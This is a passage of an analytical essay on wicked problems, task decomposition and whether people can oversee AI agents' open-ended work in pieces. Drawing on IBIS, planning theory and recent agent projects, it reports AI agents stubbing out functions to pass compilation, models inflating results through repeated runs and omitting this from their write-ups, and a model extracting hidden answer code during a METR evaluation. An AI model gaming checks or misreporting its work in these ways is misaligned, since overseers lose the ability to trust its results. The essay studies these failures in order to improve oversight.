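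The computer engineer Wei Dai objected to the inference from companies to HCH because economic theories of why firms and markets work badly nearly all assume that the participants have different interests. For example, employees distort the record of who did what because they want the credit. Copies of one person would have no such motive, and their labour would be practically free, so they could devote far more of it to coordination. Dai was still sceptical of HCH, partly because of the comparison with companies, but mainly thought that Wentworth had been too confident.

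Wentworth replied that coordination is difficult even for people who want the same thing, because they don't know enough about one another's work. He had worked at start-ups of about twenty people that had plenty of coordination problems even though hardly anyone played politics. Another participant in the discussion described a shared house during the pandemic, where the residents trusted each other completely but spent hours every week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. Replacing most of the rules with a charge of one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection that a resident took on greatly reduced the negotiating. Nobody had been cheating before, but with the price each resident could tell how much a risk would affect the others.

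The two teams that overcorrected the weight of their device are a clearer example of the same point. Both wanted to meet the limit, but neither knew what the other was doing. A rule such as "the team on the left goes first" would have helped, but being copies of one person would not, since copies with the same information tend to make the same correction. Developers could train such rules into an AI model once and use them in every position, whereas a company has to teach them to each employee. Wentworth accepted this advantage when another participant raised it, but said that people should test it on humans before basing the argument on it.

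AI agents have no careers to protect, and there is now some evidence on how they perform in teams. In the comparison by Kim and colleagues, at least one kind of AI team did worse than a single agent on five of the six tasks. Part of the loss came from a fixed computing budget, so the result doesn't refute Dai, who imagined free labour, but it does suggest that removing office politics isn't enough.

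Wentworth is therefore right that shared goals leave a large coordination problem, and his argument rests mostly on this premise. His evidence on how many subproblems resist division is weaker, because companies rarely try to cut work into fifteen-minute pieces for people who know nothing else about it. They give people larger jobs and let their knowledge overlap. For the same reason, the success of large companies is weak support for factored cognition, as Wentworth pointed out when someone cited it against him.

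The premise that one indivisible subproblem is enough to defeat decomposition is too strong when the goal is to get work done, but about right when the goal is oversight. If each of 200 essential subproblems independently has a 99% chance of being divisible, the chance that all of them are is only 13%. A team that just wants the work done can give the indivisible pieces whole to a capable person or model and divide the rest. But if the safety of the result depends on an indivisible piece that people can't judge directly, they can't vouch for the result.

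Wentworth also described a failure that can happen without conflict or ignorance. A worker deep in the tree sends back an urgent message for the person at the top instead of an answer. People at each level pass on what they find convincing, so in a huge tree the messages that reach the top may be the most persuasive ones, whether or not they are true. The repair that lets workers return objections is open to this failure, because it also lets persuasive nonsense travel upwards. Letting workers run experiments would help, because some claims would then fail a test before they travelled far.

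### Planning as an argument

Rittel and Webber wanted to replace the fixed phases of systems engineering with a process of argument. The participants keep making judgements and exposing them to criticism, and so slowly work out both what the problem is and what to do about it. In effect, this is adaptive decomposition by a group, with one representation of the problem that everybody can see and dispute.

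Rittel and Werner Kunz had already designed a tool for dividing a problem during the work, called the issue-based information system (IBIS). According to the abstract reproduced in CogNexus Institute's *Horst Rittel's Legacy*, its elements included issues, positions, arguments, questions of fact and model problems, and government agencies were trying out three manual versions. An issue is a question, a position is a possible answer to it, and arguments support or attack positions or other arguments. *Issue-Based Information Systems for Design* (1988) adds that new issues come up during the work and that people treat them the same way.

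In the freeway dispute, "Which route should the road take?" is an issue and "along the river" is a position. Residents argue against this position because the road would destroy their homes. Somebody asks whether the city could rehouse them nearby, and this becomes a new issue with its own positions. An IBIS includes the question as soon as somebody asks it, and everyone working on the bridges can see it, whereas a planner who had divided the project into surveying, bridges and junctions would have had no place for it.

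AI debate also relies on argument to expose mistakes, but it differs in who judges and in how the argument ends:

| | Argumentative planning | AI debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who argues? | People with a stake in the result | Two AI agents that each try to win |
| Who judges? | The participants, or whoever has authority over them | A human judge who takes no part in the argument |
| Can the question change? | Yes, at any time | Not in the basic scheme |
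| What ends the argument? | A deadline, a vote or a decision from above | A limit on the number of statements |

A debate follows a single path, whereas a map of issues keeps branching into related issues and has no natural end, so planners who use one still stop for reasons outside the problem. But they can discover while mapping that they have been asking the wrong question. In a debate between two AI agents over which of two reminders is better worded, by contrast, an agent gains nothing by pointing out that patients need a way to reply, unless the rules let the judge reward it. To reward it, the judge would need to know what the clinic wanted the reminders for, so the work of supplying context would return.

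### How well argument maps have worked

The people who built tools for argument maps have been fairly open about the tools' problems. *Making Argumentation Serve Design*, a 1996 chapter on recording the reasons behind designs, reports fundamental problems with IBIS and says that argumentation "does not naturally serve design". In *Hypermedia Support for Argumentation-Based Rationale*, Buckingham Shum, Selvin and colleagues (2005) recall a 1994 survey that found weak evidence, relative to the effort invested, that such tools were usable or useful. QuestMap, a commercial IBIS program, was used long-term in industry in a few cases before it disappeared from the market.

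The main obstacle was the extra work. Beginners had to separate the ideas bundled together in a remark, decide what type each one was, give it a short name and link it to the rest of the map, while also trying to design something. The designer who does this work is often not the person who later benefits from the record. Buckingham Shum and colleagues came to rely on a skilled person who draws the map during the meeting, and on templates with ready-made questions. They say the templates are much easier for beginners but suit reasonably well-structured problems. Language models could now do much of the sorting, which would reduce the work but perhaps also some of the benefit, since the tools' designers thought that the effort of sorting a subject helps people understand it.

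Buckingham Shum (1995) also found, in a study of designers, that laying out separate, competing options was inappropriate while they were developing a single complex idea step by step. The designers of the litter system for Dutch trains worked partly this way, changing the problem and one partial solution together. Requiring such designers to map three alternatives may interrupt the process through which they learn what the problem is.

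Participedia's *Combined Application of Deliberatorium and Doparie in Italy* (2015) describes the largest trial covered here, which compared an argument map with an ordinary discussion forum in Italy in 2012. The trial enrolled 640 supporters of the Italian Democratic Party to discuss electoral reform. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups of 160, balanced by age and other characteristics. Two groups used a forum and two used an IBIS-style map, in which each post could make only one point and a moderator checked that it was in the right place. Of those enrolled, 373 logged in at least once during the three-week discussion and 194 posted.

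| | Forum | Argument map |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 290 | 78 |
| Arguments per idea | Less than half as many as in the map | More than twice as many as in the forum |
| Hours of moderation | 3 | 42 |
| Further hours to turn the discussion into a map | 160 | 0 |

The map encouraged people to examine each idea more closely, but the forum produced 3.7 times as many ideas, so it may still have produced more arguments in total. The forum took 163 hours and the map 42, but nearly all the forum's hours went into converting it into a map afterwards. An organiser who didn't want a map would have needed only three hours for the forum.

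Later accounts of the experiment differ in emphasis. Iandoli, Quinto and colleagues (2018), in *Supporting Argumentation in Online Political Debate*, report that the forum produced more activity and ideas than the map, and that its users thought they had collaborated better, while the map reduced self-referential arguments and encouraged people to view and rate others' posts. Klein, Spada and Paulson describe the map more favourably, reporting that its users found it less intuitive but stayed about as engaged, interacted more and were more respectful. Both accounts may be right if "activity" in the first means posts and "interactions" in the second means views and ratings. *The medium is the message* also reports half as many highly toxic posts in structured discussions, and attributes this to people no longer needing extreme language to get attention.

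These results cover tone, effort and the number of ideas. They don't show whether a map leads people to a better electoral law or helps them notice they are asking the wrong question. The participants also supported the same party and knew their vote wouldn't bind it. A harder test would be a dispute between people who expect to lose their homes and people who want a faster drive to work.

### Closing some questions and opening others

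Turnbull and Hoppe's alternative to the concept of wickedness starts from such disputes. *Problematizing ‘wickedness’* describes a problem as highly "problematic" only when people stay so far apart politically, in their ideas, interests, institutions or practices, that they can't reach even partial answers. Practitioners respond by closing some sub-questions and opening others until some action is possible. Meanwhile, they negotiate the political distance between the parties, who adjust to one another's positions. Hoppe (2018) quotes an older remark that a researcher on such problems has to sort among questions as well as answers.

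For the freeway, a planner might settle how many cars use the existing road, because all the groups can accept a count. If every route then meets fierce opposition, the planner might ask whether a railway would do instead. This is adaptive decomposition with an added rule that the next subproblem should preferably be one whose answer the opposing groups could accept.

The rule is useful because it deals with disagreement during the work instead of leaving all of it for the final judgement. It also gives a lot of power to whoever decides which questions are closed. A planner who closes "Do we need a freeway?" early and opens "Which route?" makes the residents' best argument irrelevant. And a group that benefits from delay can deliberately refuse to move toward agreement, since the method only works if participants are at least somewhat willing to accept partial answers.

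### Small steps and steps that can be undone

Planners can also make one small change, see what happens and then decide on the next. Political scientists call this incrementalism and associate it with Charles Lindblom. It requires little foresight, and a mistake usually does limited damage. The clinic's trials with 40 appointments worked this way.

Rittel and Webber objected that a series of improvements need not improve the whole. Their example was the computerised procedure that made an organisation harder to reform. A manager can get stuck even without such side effects. Suppose the clinic's reminders and waiting list fill 190 of its 200 weekly slots, and rewording the reminders raises this to 192. Replacing all morning appointments with walk-in hours would fill 197, but if only one doctor switches, patients go to the wrong desk and the figure falls to 186. A manager who keeps only the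 changes that help will reverse the doctor's switch and stay at 192.

The objection is sound, but Rittel and Webber's advice to tackle problems at as high a level as possible also has a drawback, because high-level changes are harder to try out. Adaptive decomposition allows a middle course. The manager can use the failed trial to find out why the figure fell, and learn that the confusion came from running two systems side by side.

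The size of a step also matters less than whether people can undo it. Switching every doctor at the clinic to walk-in mornings for a month would be a large change but a fairly safe one, because the clinic could switch back. Signing a five-year contract for the reminder software would change little on the first day but would make walk-in mornings more expensive to adopt until the contract ended.

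## Which open-ended AI tasks are wicked

The clinic could try walk-in mornings for a month and then switch back. AI agents now take on work in which a failed trial may waste a few minutes of computing or do lasting harm. The five questions that distinguished the invoice from the freeway also apply to this work. The answers matter most to people who hope to supervise an AI system by checking its work in pieces.

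### Hard, ill structured or wicked

"Hard", "ill structured" and "wicked" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. A hard task takes a lot of effort or skill. Guessing a random twelve-character password is extremely hard, but it is well structured, because the login screen tests each guess at once and anyone can describe all the possible guesses in a sentence. Designing a logo for a bakery is ill structured, because nobody can list the possible designs or write down a test for a good one. But it isn't very hard, and it is hardly wicked, because only the baker has to like the result and a rejected sketch does little harm. A town official could draft a parking rule for a shopping street in an afternoon, but residents, shopkeepers and commuters may never agree on what the rule should achieve, which is one of the worst features of a wicked problem.

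The grades below are judgements about typical cases of six tasks that people give to AI, or may soon:

| Task | Is the formulation stable? | Is there an agreed test? | Do solved parts stay solved? | Can trials be undone? | Do the judges agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a stated theorem | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Porting software that has a test suite | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | Mostly |
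| A paid freelance project | Partly | Partly | Partly | Mostly | Mostly |
| An open research question in AI | Partly | Partly | Partly | Mostly | Partly |
| Judging whether a more capable model is safe | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Advising on public policy | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |

Tasks in the same row can differ a lot in how wicked they are. Removing the background from forty photographs is a freelance project, but it is nearly tame. Advice on when to grit icy roads causes fewer arguments than advice on immigration.

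### Ten thousand agents and one theorem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about ninety years, mathematicians had asked whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proved that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A group of roughly 10,000 AI agents running at once produced the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* counts the problem as one of the six that had still been open out of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

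Despite the size of these numbers, OpenAI mostly describes parallel attempts on the whole problem rather than a decomposition of it. The official problem has four versions. Proving either of the first two would show that flows stay smooth, and proving either of the others would show that they can break down. OpenAI gave these two possibilities to separate groups of agents and encouraged the groups to try different approaches. It later used its coding tool Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and put them into new prompts. The group that found the proof had received one of these prompts.

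OpenAI doesn't say that anyone assigned parts of the proof to particular agents, or explain how the agents within a group shared the work. The agents sent each other 2.7 million messages on this problem, so they may well have divided the work as they went along. The result is good evidence that a very large group of agents can make progress on one hard problem, but it isn't evidence for factored cognition, because nothing suggests that the agents worked without knowing the larger problem.

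An easier problem also helped. Nearly 100 agents had settled a similar question about the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other famous problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. A simpler related problem differs from a subproblem because solving it may supply ideas without supplying part of the answer. Deciding where to send the agents also required judging which problem looked promising, which no proof checker could have done.

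Proving a theorem gets five yeses in the table because of how people can check the result. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a small program can verify every inference. The proof decomposes fully into steps that each follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. People only have to read the statement of the theorem and the definitions it relies on. Nobody needed to read the roughly 130 billion tokens the agents produced while working on the problem, which would take a person more than 700 years of nonstop reading at 250 words a minute.

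The search for the proof was still ill structured, for the reasons Simon gave in discussing theorem proving. The task was therefore very hard and partly ill structured, but tame.

### Half a million lines of code

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a project in which agents clearly did divide the work. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. He had about 64 copies of Claude at a time translate Bun's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust, and merged the result after 11 days. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he has an interest in the outcome. But the new version is in everyday use, including in Anthropic's own coding tool.

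Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Other copies of Claude worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory and recorded this in a second guide. After a trial on three files, the copies translated all 1,448. For each file, one copy wrote the translation, two others looked for mistakes, and another applied their corrections. Like the architect's early choice of a style, the guides settled questions that affected every part of the translation.

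The parts were still not independent. About two minutes into the full run, agents sharing the same working files began undoing each other's changes. Sumner also wanted to divide the new program into about a hundred units that could compile separately, but the old code had circular dependencies. Resolving these revealed about 16,000 compiler errors. When he asked the agents to get every unit to compile, they replaced troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, which satisfied the request without making the program work. He changed the instructions so that reviewers would reject such workarounds.

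This much reopening might have made a project with weaker tests fail. The compiler showed the agents exactly which lines were broken, and Bun's test suite made more than a million checks. The suite was written in a third language, so it worked equally well for the old program and the new one. Two days after the first full run of the automatic tests, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

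The finished program passed every test but still had 19 known regressions, meaning things that had worked before and no longer did. In one of them, an agent had written 64 as a temporary value, and nobody replaced it at a later stage as intended. This cut the number of file names the program could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, too few for some real projects. Another came from a line that looks almost the same in both languages. In Rust, the released version of the program leaves out a certain kind of check, along with any useful work done inside it. A reviewer who compares the two lines without remembering this difference will probably approve the translation.

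Nineteen is a small number for a program of this size, and the new version also fixed 128 old bugs. But a port is an unusually favourable software project, because the old program already defines what the new one should do. Someone who asks for an entirely new program has to discover the requirements during the work, as the clinic did.

### Work for a client

Many freelance projects are ill structured, but AI agents have become much better at them. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests agents on real paid freelance projects and measures how often judges consider the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5%. Thirteen months later, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

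The research group Epoch AI tried something similar with its own work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against the standards Epoch expects of people. The following month, Hong (2026) tested six models, including two newer ones, and found that none met the standard for an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

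These results are consistent because the 65% is an average score on a rubric, and a model can score 65% without finishing any task well enough to use. A chart with the right data and colours but a misleading axis meets most of the criteria, but an editor would still send it back. The tasks also required models to find the relevant context themselves, which a self-contained subproblem is supposed to make unnecessary.

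A freelance project is rated "partly" for its formulation because clients often learn what they want from the first draft. The Remote Labor Index scores only finished results, so an agent gets no credit for asking a question that would have changed the assignment. But a single client can usually settle any disagreement by accepting or refusing the work, so most freelance projects are ill structured but not very wicked.

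### Research with and without a number to improve

Some AI research is nearly tame because it aims to improve a number. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2026) in which parallel agents improved the training of a strong model supervised only by a weaker one. This counts as AI alignment research because the setup stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The agents were scored on the trained model's performance and did better than a limited human baseline. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more concerned about conceptual research, which has no such number and often no experiment that could settle the question.

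Agents can go wrong even when a task has a numerical score. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which two models each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better way of training an AI model. Epoch AI compared their results with a method that humans had recently invented and neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous assessment that ignores how much it slowed training. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

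Both models also inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs so that some would score well by chance. Their reasoning showed that they knew the repeats would have this effect. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

Checking work in pieces can miss errors in how an agent selected a piece. Suppose that ten identical runs vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point. The best run will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the new method does nothing. A reviewer who repeats the calculations for that run will find no mistake, because the run is genuine. To notice the problem, the reviewer has to know that there were nine other runs and that the agent picked the best one.

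Kirgis and colleagues went further and tested agents on tasks with no number to optimize. They took the main questions from two unpublished research papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for using the model, and a separate computing budget. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

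The agents did nearly all the engineering without help. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas resembled those of the human researchers, but the agents abandoned these ideas after small, weak tests. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other had to design a detector for new data that differ from what a certain kind of model expects. It ruled out six approaches within fourteen hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could rely on the model's internal workings. One of the human researchers, Viet Nguyen, called this reasoning a "proof by example" fallacy.

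Changing the question can help, as it did for the designers of the litter system for Dutch trains, who arrived at one of their best designs that way. The agent's mistake was to switch to a question it could seemingly answer with its failures while it still had 110 hours left to try something else.

AI reviewers also told the agents about many of the faults that the human experts later named, including the narrow, hand-picked examples. But the reviewers put the most damaging faults in long lists beside minor ones, without identifying which one should have made the agents start again. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims.

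Checking the pieces did work for false results. In five cases, a helper agent invented or misreported a result, and the agent in charge, which had instructions to check its helpers' work, caught all five. It is harder to check a decision to abandon an idea, because that requires a comparison with what might have happened otherwise, not just with the data.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The agents also had to produce a paper and could not report failure instead. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same problems, though that agent ran out of money instead of leaving it unspent. Both models are well behind the best ones of late 2026. Newer models in Epoch's experiment did better, but probably because they had already seen the human method in their training data. One of them, Claude Fable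 5.1, tried to rebuild that method and gave up after several experiments went badly.

Human researchers don't fully agree on what good research is either. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on roughly a quarter of them, and about half the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. Research therefore gets only "partly" for agreement. But most of that disagreement is about whether something is true, new or important, and later work can often settle it.

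Epoch AI has divided the research done at AI companies into more than sixty tasks and rated from 0 to 5 how far AI can automate each. The ratings help track progress, but a high rating for every task wouldn't show that AI could run a project. Someone would still have to decide which task to do next and when a disappointing result is a reason to stop.

### Whether the next model is safe

Before releasing a model, a developer wants to know what the model can do and what it is likely to do. In its predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) used a set of software tasks to try to measure what the model could do. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR concluded that its measurement depended heavily on how it detected and counted cheating.

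Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails the other 30. Its success rate is 50% if the cheats count as failures, 62.5% if the evaluator leaves those tasks out, and 70% if they count as successes. These rates measure slightly different things. Counting cheats as failures shows how often the model did what the evaluator wanted, but may underestimate what the model could do if it tried the task honestly. The 50 "honest" successes also include any cheating that the evaluator missed.

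Tests of a model can become less reliable as the model becomes more capable, because it may be better at finding their weaknesses. Better code doesn't have this effect on the tests of a software port. METR's finding doesn't prove that every stronger model will cheat more, since the rate of cheating also depends on the instructions a model receives. But it shows why the table gives this task a "no" for an agreed test. As Bowkis and colleagues warned, the decisive evidence may come only after release.

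A written threshold helps less than one might expect. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The threshold is met when AI capabilities are advancing, or Anthropic expects them to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said in a filing for investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its investigation of Anthropic, thinks the evidence shows that Anthropic has already crossed it.

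*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At the bottom of that range, Anthropic would be well short of the threshold for the speed of research, and at the top it would be far past it. Someone has to decide how much certainty is enough and whether those months are the right period for comparison. The safety of a particular model is harder to quantify than the speed of research.

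Bowkis and colleagues' worry about shared assumptions also applies here. If researchers discover that a model can tell when it is being tested, they have to reopen every earlier result that assumed it couldn't. Other results, such as a check that nobody has stolen the model, would still hold.

Most of the present difficulty in deciding whether to release the model is about facts. A reliable test, if one existed, could make the argument about what risk to accept much clearer. That argument would still involve values. People who all put the chance of a serious disaster at one in a thousand could disagree about releasing the model, since a patient hoping for a new medicine, an investor and someone who expects no benefit may want different limits.

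### Advice to a government

An AI adviser can look up laws, forecast costs and draft a plan, and experts can check much of this work. Problems arise when the parts have to support a decision. Suppose a government asks whether it should promote self-driving cars to reduce emissions. Pérez-Ortiz cites an estimate that automation cuts a car's emissions in use by 21% on average by improving fuel economy. But people may drive more when they can read or sleep on the way, and estimates of the extra distance range from 2% to 47%.

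If the 21% saving applies to each kilometre, the car's emissions per kilometre fall to 0.79 times their previous level, and the saving disappears when the distance driven rises by about 27%. An increase of 2% would leave total emissions 19% lower, while an increase of 47% would make them 16% higher. An engineer could check the fuel figure perfectly without learning how much driving will increase. When researchers also counted manufacturing and new infrastructure, self-driving electric cars produced about 8% more emissions than ordinary electric ones.

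A better adviser could narrow the range, which would be very useful. It could also identify options that nobody should want. If one freeway route is longer, costs more and destroys more homes than another, the planner can drop it without deciding whose interests matter most. Pérez-Ortiz recommends showing the remaining trade-offs openly instead of combining them into one score. People can then check separately that each remaining option has the benefits and drawbacks claimed for it, but they still have to choose among the options.

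The formulation of the problem often changes too. Pérez-Ortiz cites a review of 25 projects that used generative AI in poorer countries, in fields such as health care, farming and education. The reviewers found that problems "tended to be nested, with one issue revealing others". This resembles Rittel and Webber's poverty example, although the projects delivered services rather than advising governments.

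Some evidence points the other way. In a study of a computer model of the world economy and environment, six of 21 proposed policies produced most of the improvement. If the same were true of the real world, a government could concentrate on a few large questions. But that conclusion depends on the model being right about how the policies interact, and on people accepting its measure of improvement.

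### What rising scores leave open

An agent can do an ill-structured task without anyone dividing it into parts. Given a freelancer's brief for a video, the agent may change its plan ten times before delivering the finished work. A rising score on such tasks shows that agents produce good work more often, but not that someone who sees only a piece of the work could tell whether it is good.

A task can be easier or harder to divide for checking than for production. The finished Navier–Stokes proof can be checked entirely in separate parts, though nobody knows how far the agents divided the search for it. The agents' research papers were harder to check in parts. The work included hundreds of separate experiments, but the expert reviewers objected mainly to the reasoning that connected them. A developer therefore can't infer how well a task divides for checking from how the agents did it.

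Higher scores make imperfect checks more useful. Suppose a client judges finished work correctly 80% of the time, whether it is good or bad. If 2.5% of an agent's work is good, only about 9% of the work the client accepts will be good. If 41.3% is good, that share rises to 74%, even though the client's judgement hasn't improved. If agents eventually succeed 80% of the time, 94% of accepted work will be good.

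That calculation assumes that the client keeps catching four out of five bad results. As agents improve, the obvious failures may disappear first, leaving the ones that clients tend to miss. If the client then catches only one bad result in five, the 94% falls to 80%, which is no better than with no check. A model that deliberately hid its mistakes would make things even worse.

The Remote Labor Index could help settle how well people can check freelance work in parts. Judges have already compared whole results with those of professionals. Researchers could give parts of the same results to other reviewers, none of whom would see the whole, and test whether their combined verdicts identify the same successes. Unlike the rise from 2.5% to 41.3%, a match would be direct evidence that people can oversee ill-structured work in pieces.

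### Which answers could change

One argument that better models will tame most of these tasks comes from AI research. Mowshowitz reports that METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing. The agents that failed to write publishable papers don't disprove this, because people at a company can choose the questions and judge the results while agents do the engineering, and the company's newest internal models may be better at the whole job. The acceleration shows that research can speed up while people still supply the judgement, but not whether they will still be able to judge the results at ten times the speed.

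The stability of the formulation is probably the easiest to improve. A model with information on how hundreds of clinics had introduced reminders would have accounted for the replies from the start. People can also replace a vague problem with a precise one, as Wen and colleagues did by giving their agents a score, but the precise problem may be a different one. Pérez-Ortiz describes how social networks treat clicks and viewing time as a sign of what people want, which gives engineers a tame problem. An audit of Twitter found that ranking posts this way spread more hostile content, and that users did not prefer the political posts selected for them.

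People can also create new tests. Lean made it possible to check a very long proof automatically, and years of work on Bun's tests made the port possible. Such tests are hardest to build for the safety of new models, which may learn to get around them.

When work takes less effort, reopening a finished part is less of a setback, but it doesn't necessarily happen less often. In the earlier model of a project with forty parts, once twenty were finished, each new solution reopened about as many parts as it closed. Agents who worked a hundred times faster would solve and reopen parts a hundred times faster. To make progress, they would need to be less likely to disturb other parts, for example by keeping the whole project in view. A human checker who sees one part at a time would lack that overview.

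AI has already made some decisions easier to undo. Sumner writes that until very recently, the choice of a programming language was a one-way decision for a project like Bun. Reversing it with AI took 11 days and about $165,000 of computing at list prices. Simulations may also let planners make more of their mistakes before anything is built. But faster planning can't give residents back their old neighbourhood once it has been demolished.

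Agreement among the judges depends least on how capable the model is. A model might still find a compromise nobody had considered, such as a tunnel paid for by a toll, and residents could then accept a freeway they had opposed. But a very persuasive model might win the same acceptance without improving the plan, and someone would have to judge which had happened.
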